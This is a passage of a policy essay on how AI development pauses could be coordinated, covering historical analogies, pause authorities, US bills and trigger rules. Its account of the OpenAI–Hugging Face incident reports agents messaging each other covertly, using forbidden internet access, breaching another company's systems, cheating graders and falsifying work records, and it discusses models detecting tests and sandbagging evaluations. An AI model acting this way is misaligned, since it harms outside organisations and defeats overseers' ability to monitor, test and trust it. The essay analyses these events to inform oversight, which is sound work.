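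The United States would still lose ground by slowing down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. A year would be enough to improve security, though, and poor security may threaten the lead more than a slowdown does. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing research while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States further ahead at higher levels of capability.

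In the worked example, a follower that stole the leader's weights would immediately jump from 18 points to 24, matching the leader in capability but still trailing in compute. Parrack points out that if China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China. Two countries with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of work from them.

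A joint halt would not by itself stop followers from copying the leader. A follower that cannot train during the pause could still collect answers from the leader's public models and train on them after the restart, a practice called distillation. If the leader stops selling access to prevent this, it loses revenue. A pause meant to preserve the capability gap would need a rule on distillation and would have to count stolen progress as cheating.

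### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival governments have tried to fix their relative positions before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. They also agreed not to build new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

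Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and knew that it would settle for the lower figure. In return for accepting 60%, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted scrapped, and the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The limits on fortifications made 60% worth more to Japan, because its rivals would find it harder to fight near Japanese waters. Some Japanese leaders also thought that an unlimited race against American industry would leave them with much less than 60%.

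The treaty stopped an expensive battleship race, but competition moved to ships whose numbers it did not limit. A navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The powers soon made cruisers built to both limits their standard design. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well.

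Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. Japan had demanded a common upper limit for the largest navies, and it left the next naval conference when the others refused. Resentment of the ratio was only one cause. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and opponents of naval limits had gained much more political influence. But the ratio gave them an easy complaint, because the treaty stated that Japan was to remain weaker.

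Relative position would be harder to measure in an AI pause than it was among navies. Inspectors can count battleships, which take years to build. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the stock of advanced chips, which is large and physical, but a fixed ratio of chips would leave companies free to compete on better algorithms. The naval precedent suggests they would do so immediately, since navies began competing on cruisers as soon as battleships were limited.

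### Formula One's frozen engines

Formula One normally lets engine makers compete on power, but it has frozen engine designs to save money, first in 2007. During that freeze, makers could still change parts to improve reliability, and some of those changes also added power. Renault complained that it had fallen behind, and the FIA let it modify its engine for 2009.

A second freeze ran from 2022 to the end of 2025. Red Bull had lobbied for it because its engine supplier, Honda, was leaving and Red Bull did not want to pay for a development race against large carmakers. Renault was again short of power. In 2023 its team, Alpine, asked for help in closing the gap, but the other makers did not agree. The following year, Renault announced that it would stop making Formula One engines after 2025. The freeze was at most one cause, since cost was a large part of the decision, but a company in last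 place that cannot develop its product has little reason to stay.

The FIA's rules for the new engines introduced in 2026 give makers who fall behind a way to catch up. As first published, the rules require the FIA to compare the makers' combustion engines at set points in the season. A maker whose engine is between 2% and 4% less powerful than the best may introduce one extra upgrade, and a maker more than 4% behind may introduce two. Rivals don't vote on these upgrades, whereas Alpine's request failed because it needed their votes.

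The allowance lets the maker of a slower engine work on it but does not itself add power, so the leader loses its advantage only if the follower's engineers succeed. It also rewards a maker for making its engine appear slow. A maker whose engine is 1.9% behind gets no allowance, so it might turn the power down slightly before the FIA measures it. An AI developer could similarly withhold its best model from a test.

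### Who should be allowed to catch up?

The leaders' case for preserving the gap is that they earned it and will not sign away what they could keep by racing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI progress only to resume in a worse position looks like a blunder. American companies add a political argument. Anthropic's 2026 paper on the contest with China says that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage". The company wants to make catching up harder. A Chinese negotiator who read the paper would struggle to believe that an American offer to preserve relative positions was only about safety.

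A follower can object that a pause turns a temporary disadvantage into a permanent one. In the worked example, the follower can tolerate being six months behind if it expects to catch up, but its position is much worse if a treaty forbids it from trying. New companies have an even stronger objection, because they have no existing position for the rule to protect. Gul regards China's large pool of developers as its main strength, and that pool depends on companies being able to rise quickly.

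Some followers might accept a freeze anyway. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum interval between one lab's major releases, starting with a delay of perhaps two weeks that grows by two weeks each time, up to a ceiling. It argues that Chinese companies would lose little, because a few weeks is short compared with how far behind they already are, and that they would catch up faster. But if every release is delayed by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Followers would gain ground if their models fell below the threshold for a major release, because the delay would then apply only to the leaders. The leaders could also keep improving their models in private, so the gap between released models might close while the gap between the labs' best models grew.

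The post also compares this to the Soviet Union accepting a small American advantage in the SALT arms talks, but the 1972 agreement was more complicated. It froze the number of missile launchers, of which the Soviet Union had more, while the United States had more warheads and long-range bombers. Each side could tell its public that it was ahead on something. China and the United States might find a similar balance, because the United States leads in chips and models while China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, according to Wang.

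Payments could settle some of the remaining disagreement. In the earlier illustration, a shared pause that preserved positions left the leader 5 units better off and the follower 1 unit worse off. If the leader paid the follower between 1 and 5 units, both would gain. If the pause let the follower catch up instead, the leader would end up 1 unit worse off and the follower 4 better off, so the follower would have to pay the leader. The total gain is 4 units in the first case and 3 in the second, so with these invented numbers, at least, it is better to preserve positions and compensate the follower.

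Some ways of compensating a follower would change its position relative to the leader. Cash would help cover a follower's salaries and the cost of its idle chips, but the follower could also use it to buy more chips for the restart. Giving it chips directly would close part of the compute gap that the leader was trying to keep. A follower with access to the leader's finished models could serve its customers without improving its own research much, as long as the terms forbade distillation. Safety research is probably the easiest thing for a leader to share, since the leader also wants its rivals' models to be safe.

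New companies need an allowance more than a payment. A pause could let any developer well below the frontier continue up to a fixed level, while companies already above that level stop. In the worked example, if the limit were 15 points, a newcomer at 10 could grow for five months and still be behind both the follower at 18 and the leader at 24. The follower's lead over the newcomer would shrink from eight points to three, and it might reasonably object to standing still while a company behind it advances. This is easier to accept in a short pause. The longer the pause lasts, the more the allowance has to resemble Formula One's, with regular measurements and a published formula, because the companies stuck behind will otherwise want to leave.

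## Who should decide that a pause begins?

In motor racing, a race director who works for no team decides when to slow the field. AI has nobody in that position. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator with some of the necessary powers, and the leading American companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors. But as of early December 2026, no American law makes anyone responsible for declaring an industry-wide pause.

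### What the authority needs

The authority that triggers a pause must be independent of every competitor, which rules out officials who own shares in a developer and evaluators whose fees depend on the result. It also needs information from inside the companies, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. An authority that sees only released products will learn of a hazard late, perhaps after the model has helped build its successor. The authority must be able to act within days or even hours, and its order must stop the same work at every company at the same time. Companies also need a way to appeal an order they think is mistaken.

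These requirements conflict with one another. The people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer. An outside evaluator can learn a lot from access similar to an employee's, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Equal treatment can also seem unfair, because if one company's careless security lets a model escape, its better-run rivals have to stop too.

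Speed conflicts most directly with appeal. Suppose the hazard is real with probability r, and that each day of continued work would then do h units of expected harm. Each day of pausing costs c units. If an appeal suspends the order, every day of the appeal costs rh on average. If the order stays in force, every day costs c. The order should therefore stay in force during the appeal if:

rh > c

If a real hazard would do 100 units of harm a day and a pause would do 2, the order should stand during an appeal whenever the hazard has more than a 2% chance of being real. These figures are invented, but a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe will usually pass this test. The length of the appeal doesn't affect the comparison, but it matters a great deal to a company that the authority has stopped by mistake. A deadline for the ruling, such as two weeks, would limit the damage.

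The authority can more easily justify ordering a pause first and hearing appeals later when the order covers all competitors. If it wrongly stops one company for two months, that company's rivals keep the progress they made in that time, even if the company later wins its appeal. If it wrongly stops everyone, they all lose money, but the gaps between them should stay roughly the same.

Whoever decides will also need protection from lobbying at the critical moment, which the race director at Abu Dhabi in 2021 did not have.

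### A pause that follows a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, tries to limit this discretion by tying the pause to a test. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already released, and stops publishing related research.
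3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use. A third party, such as an auditor or a regulator, should probably oversee this.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might need to be stricter than the one that started the pause.

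Somebody still has to write the test, run it and judge whether a result counts as a failure. Alaga and Schuett deliberately leave the threshold open, and they do not define a "similar" model. Whoever defines similarity decides which rivals have to stop, which affects their relative positions. If similarity depended on training compute, for example, a company that had reached the same capability with less compute could continue.

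They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who calls the pause | What a refuser faces | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, for itself | Public pressure | Each developer, for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer whose model fails, by notifying the others | A contractual penalty | The developers together |
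| Mutual auditor | The auditor that all the developers share | A claim for breach of contract | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | A regulator, once a developer reports a failure | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Under voluntary pausing, developers would publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders could raise concerns and press them to stop. This needs no contract or new law, and companies could respond quickly to a hazard that nobody had foreseen. But a developer that refuses to pause risks only its reputation, and public attention may fade if pauses are rare. A developer that runs its own tests can also choose ones that its models will pass, deliberately or not. Alaga and Schuett prefer all the other versions to this one.

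A pausing agreement is a contract under which developers commission outside tests, watch one another for breaches and send disputes to an independent arbitrator. A company could pay the penalty and continue development, so the penalty would have to be large and tied to revenue. Alternatively, each developer could sign up separately with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum would make pausing a condition of membership and tell members when a model had failed a test. It could presumably expel a member that refused to pause, but expulsion might harm the company much less than losing months of training.

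A mutual auditor is one organisation that tests every participant's models, tells the other participants about a failure and decides when they may restart. Everyone then faces the same tests, and the auditor can see at least some of what the developers do during the pause. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could act as the auditor, ARC Evals, which has since become METR.

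Pausing requirements would put the scheme into law. Developers would have to commission an external auditor and immediately report any failure to a regulator. The regulator would alert the other companies, supervise the investigation and fine anyone who broke the rules. Only this version involves a democratically accountable body in the decision, and the paper recommends it as the eventual goal. It also warns that legislation is slow, that companies will lobby for weak rules, and that a government friendly to the industry may expect its regulator not to enforce them.

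### Would one auditor be enough?

Critics of the scheme doubt that a single auditor would keep the whole market. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would start offering it, and a developer could look for an auditor respectable enough to reassure the public but lenient enough to let it continue. Auditors might then compete by lowering their standards. An auditor that ordered a pause could also be sued by its own client for lost profits, which would make it hesitate in doubtful cases. Versions of the scheme that depend on publicity or on rivals watching each other could also miss private deals, since outsiders may not know that a company has supplied a dangerous model to one confidential customer.

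AI models have breached other companies' systems during safety testing. This makes another objection less persuasive than it was in 2023, namely that development need not stop, because a model that fails a test does no harm until somebody deploys it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Meta had become the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose such a breach.

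The market problem is smaller if companies can't choose their auditors. AI Futures Project suggests the government should require a set of outside risk assessors to examine every frontier developer, and should combine their estimates using the same weights for each company. Having several assessors also makes it harder for any one of them to start or prevent a pause.

How much harder depends on the voting rule. Suppose each assessor has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe one, and that they make their mistakes independently:

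| Rule for starting a pause | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm on a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| A single assessor decides | 80% | 5% |
| Any one of three is enough | 99% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 0.7% |

Two votes out of three do better than a single assessor on both counts. Real assessors would gain less, because they would use similar tests and so make some of the same mistakes. Averaging their estimates, unlike voting, could let a single outlier trigger a pause. If the limit on risk is 1% a month and the estimates are 0.5%, 0.5% and 4%, the average is about 1.7%, which is over the limit. The middle estimate, 0.5%, is under it.

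*Coordinated Pausing* says competitors might try to trigger a pause themselves. A leader might do so dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and if companies use different auditors, one that is behind might want a pause so it can catch up. The paper suggests that open testing and whistleblowers could prevent this, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams. However, only a few people were involved when Renault planned a deliberate crash to bring out the safety car at the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix.

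### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and how much the regulator can demand.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version. It relies on independent verification organisations to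 test models and sets no binding federal safety standards. An official who wanted to block a model would therefore find it harder to cite a rule the company had broken.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would establish a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said that the law should require them everywhere.

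The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft, comes closest to creating an authority that could start a pause. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external use. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said this emergency power was for "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would also provide for civil penalties and due process, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

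A company whose release is blocked can go on training its next model, so a block does not pause development. Meanwhile, a rival whose slightly weaker model already has approval can take the blocked company's customers. Blocking one company at a time would therefore change relative positions. CAISI's power to demand limits on growth could slow the whole field, but the draft has companies specify the limits. CAISI would have to insist on comparable limits for everyone, or the most cautious company would lose ground.

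The draft's other weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold during the wait.

None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could add its own trigger. A state trigger would help if Congress set a weak standard, but companies might receive conflicting orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland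 Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, so Congress would need to settle whether Commerce or Homeland Security had final authority.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examine could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies".

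*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft sensibly has outsiders find the facts and a public official act on them. But it gives the official only narrow power to act, and Anthropic, which proposed that limit, is one of the companies most likely to face an order. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had asked the Senate to ensure that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They also wanted audits to be mandatory and independent.

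### Auditors without the power to stop anyone

Some outside scrutiny will begin before any of these bills can pass. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

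An internal safety team belongs to one of the competitors, so it could not credibly call a pause for the others, however sincere its members are. An auditor hired by one company likewise has no authority over another. Both could still give evidence to a body that did have authority, provided the auditor's contract allowed it to report outside the company. Amodei regards the accord as similar to the plan for embedded evaluators, and writes that Anthropic has already begun working with some of these evaluators.

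METR has better access than most evaluators. It has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and many companies have shared information with it for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But the companies cooperate voluntarily, and the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, which a regulator enforcing a numerical limit would need. METR could serve as an expert witness now, but it would need legal backing to do more. A private organisation would also probably not want sole responsibility for stopping an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

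AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify evaluators, as it does the bodies that accredit colleges or inspect ships. Shipowners generally choose and pay their own inspectors, so a similar system for AI would need a rule against companies switching to more lenient evaluators. A government agency could do the auditing itself, but giving it the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress.

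The Frontier Model Forum is the weakest of these candidates, because frontier developers founded it and belong to it. Members that stood to lose from a pause could press it not to call one, and companies outside it would have good reason to distrust its motives if it did. It could still be useful for passing on warnings quickly, which doesn't require the power to decide that a pause begins.

### Could a government punish one company?

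A public regulator is independent of the competitors but not of politics. The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and a president might want to hurt a company that criticised the administration or help one that supported it. AI Futures Project considers this a particular danger where the law depends on judgements of risk. An assessor can call one company's safety plan inadequate and a rival's acceptable, and it may be impossible to prove bias.

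It replies that a uniform limit on compute would apply to all frontier companies and would be much harder to aim at a particular company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but outsiders could detect this more easily because exceeding the limit is a yes-or-no matter.

This is a good argument for simple rules, though it goes a little too far. As Larsen and Dean's example showed, the same cap can force much deeper cuts on one company than on its rival. A government that knew how each company used its compute could choose a cap that looked neutral but mainly hurt one of them. It could also start a pause just before a disfavoured company's largest training run. Fixing the formula before anyone knows whom it will hurt would make both harder.

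Secrecy makes favouritism easier, because a company that doesn't know the rules can't show that officials have treated it differently from its rivals. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and Nolan reports critics' warning that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

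A government may also refuse to call a pause when one is needed, perhaps because it fears a fall in the stock market or the loss of a lead over China. Requiring both a finding from evaluators and the signature of a minister or secretary would guard against a malicious pause, but it would also let a reluctant government veto a necessary one.

Congress could split the decision so that a hostile official could not start a pause alone and a reluctant official could not block it from starting. If two of three independent assessors found that a model had crossed a published threshold, a pause of perhaps 14 days would begin automatically for every company above a set size. The regulator would then have to publish its reasons for extending or ending the pause, and the order would stay in force during any court appeal. The assessors would become obvious targets for lobbying, so they would need fixed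 terms and secure funding.

### Beyond one country

An American regulator can make American companies pause, but its order has no force in China. Beijing would probably not accept CAISI as a neutral judge, given the dispute over whether CAISI's estimates of China's progress are political. AI Futures Project expects that agreeing on auditors would be harder for the two governments than choosing them alone would be for the United States.

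An international agency could be independent of any one government, but its member states would control what happened after it issued a warning. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country's breach of nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty. An AI agency on the same model could not punish either of the countries that matter most. A joint technical panel might be easier to create. Its members would examine the evidence and announce whether a shared threshold had been crossed, and each government would then order its own companies to stop. Either government could ignore the panel, but only publicly, so the other would know at once that it was pausing alone.

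## What should trigger a pause, and what should end it?

An authority with the power to call a pause needs to know which events justify using it. Four kinds of trigger are available: a failed test for dangerous capabilities, a serious incident, a measured speed-up in AI-driven research, and an estimated risk above a ceiling. Legislators could turn each into a rule:

| Trigger | Example of a rule | When it would fire |
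|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Assessors find that a model can break into well-defended networks without human help | Before release, and perhaps during training |
| Serious incident | A developer's AI agents enter another organisation's systems without permission | After some harm |
| Measured speed-up | Capabilities advance at twice their earlier rate, largely because AI is doing the research | Months after the speed-up begins |
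| Estimated risk | Assessors put a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next month above 1% | In principle, before the dangerous work starts |

The speed-up rule is close to one in Anthropic's safety policy, and the risk rule comes from AI Futures Project. The other two rules are illustrations. "Existential catastrophe" here means human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control to AI.

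### A failed test

In a test for dangerous capabilities, assessors try to get a model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions, so they can find hazards before the public is exposed to them. Alaga and Schuett, whose scheme relies on these tests to trigger a pause, want a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive. They also want to avoid missing dangerous models, but a higher threshold makes misses more likely.

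Testing can itself be dangerous. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at the time.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that often reasoned about how to satisfy the program that would grade them. A model that reasons this way could behave well in a test and differently elsewhere, and evaluators might never see how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

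A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that never suspects a test. A failure is no weaker as evidence, because a model that misbehaves when it thinks someone may be checking would probably misbehave unwatched too. A model could also do badly on capability tests on purpose. AI Futures Project worries that companies might train their models to do this, but thinks auditors could probably catch them by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

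### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose assessors test 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Like the single assessor in the previous section, the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. It catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models but also fails about 50 safe ones, so only 14% of its alarms are real.

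| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 8 | 2 | 50 | 14% |
| A higher threshold, which catches 60% and wrongly fails 1% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| A second, independent test must confirm the first | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 72% |
| A single test, with dangerous models hiding their ability half the time | 4 | 6 | 50 | 7% |

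If developers submitted 20 models a year, the single test would cause about one false alarm a year and one justified pause every six years.

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. In the previous section's example, a day of a real hazard did 100 units of harm and a day of pausing did 2, so pausing made sense whenever the hazard had more than a 2% chance of being real. A 14% chance is well above that threshold. Repeated false alarms create a political problem, though, because companies that had stopped six times for nothing would probably resist a seventh order to pause.

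One solution is to make the first pause short. If every alarm triggered a 60-day pause, a single test of each of the 1,000 models would lead to about 3,450 days of pausing. If each alarm instead triggered a 14-day pause, extended to 60 days only if a second test confirmed the first, the total would fall to about 1,210 days. The authority would still pause all 8 dangerous models that the first test caught, but it would wrongly release an average of 1.6 of them after two weeks.

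### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents in a shared software store. OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work alone and without internet access. Later that month, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet use, but the leaders handling the security response in July did not know how much this mattered. On 4 July, the agents' activity disabled the software store. OpenAI's staff repaired it and restarted the hacking tests.

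Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores, because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked. The investigators concentrated on one week in July and did not check OpenAI's account of the rest.

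The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and it took another day to connect the two. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

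A rule written beforehand against agents entering another organisation's systems would have started a pause, but probably not until 20 July, nine days after the breach began. A rule against any forbidden internet access could have triggered one in late May, about six weeks before the breach, if the team that noticed the access had been required to report it. But the stricter rule would trigger pauses very often. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Perhaps minor escapes should stop only the run in which they happen, and a breach of outside systems should stop everyone.

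A pause trigger that a company applies to itself is hard for rivals to rely on. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" tier, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that tier, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI did pause some training, which is part of what the tier would have required.

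An incident trigger also depends on companies disclosing their incidents. In September, Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that his company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, and that it was not alone (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

OpenAI's new internal procedure is a better model. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An industry-wide rule could give a developer 72 hours to show that it had contained an incident before the whole field had to stop. The case for stopping the whole field is that the same kind of incident could happen at other developers. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thinks every frontier company should act as if the breach had been its own.

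Incidents are convincing evidence for a pause, but they come late. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Using incidents as a trigger is therefore useful only if small accidents happen before large ones.

The breach also exposed a problem for triggers that depend on tests. Many agents were inclined to change the records of their own work to hide their cheating from the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. For each test, assessors will need a record that the model cannot alter.

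### A measured speed-up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing the research, not just growth in compute or other inputs.

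METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. In November, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

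A trigger set at a speed-up of 2 would not have fired on the main estimate of 1.9. The top of the interval would have set it off, while the bottom was far below it. The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. If a company's models gained 10 points a year before the change and 19 afterwards, the speed-up is 1.9, but measured against a more typical earlier rate of 12 points, it is only 1.6. A rule would have to specify in advance which estimate and which baseline to use, or companies would argue over them once the result was known.

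Anthropic took months to decide that it had met the threshold. In August, it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of the report, according to Brinsa. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

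On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in mid-July, nearly four months passed before it said so, which at double speed amounts to nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

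Quicker measures are less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR also used to run experiments comparing developers' speed with and without AI, but more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without it (METR, 2026). This probably makes METR's estimate of the speed-up too low.

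In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This may be consistent with overall AI progress becoming only twice as fast. Cotra reasons that compute also contributes to AI capabilities, so researchers' methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times. A pause triggered when progress reaches twice its old pace may therefore begin only after AI has transformed how the research is done.

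A sudden advance can also cause a false alarm. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A rule based only on speed could have triggered a pause then, whether or not AI was doing the research. Anthropic's second condition guards against this, but it is harder to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but rivals will not want to stop work because of evidence they cannot see. A regulator would need to see all of it in confidence and be respected enough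 for rivals to trust its verdict.

Tracking public releases is no substitute for tracking unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at a milestone instead of a rate. The milestone, Automated Coder, is the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Team members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They acknowledge that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

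### A ceiling on estimated risk

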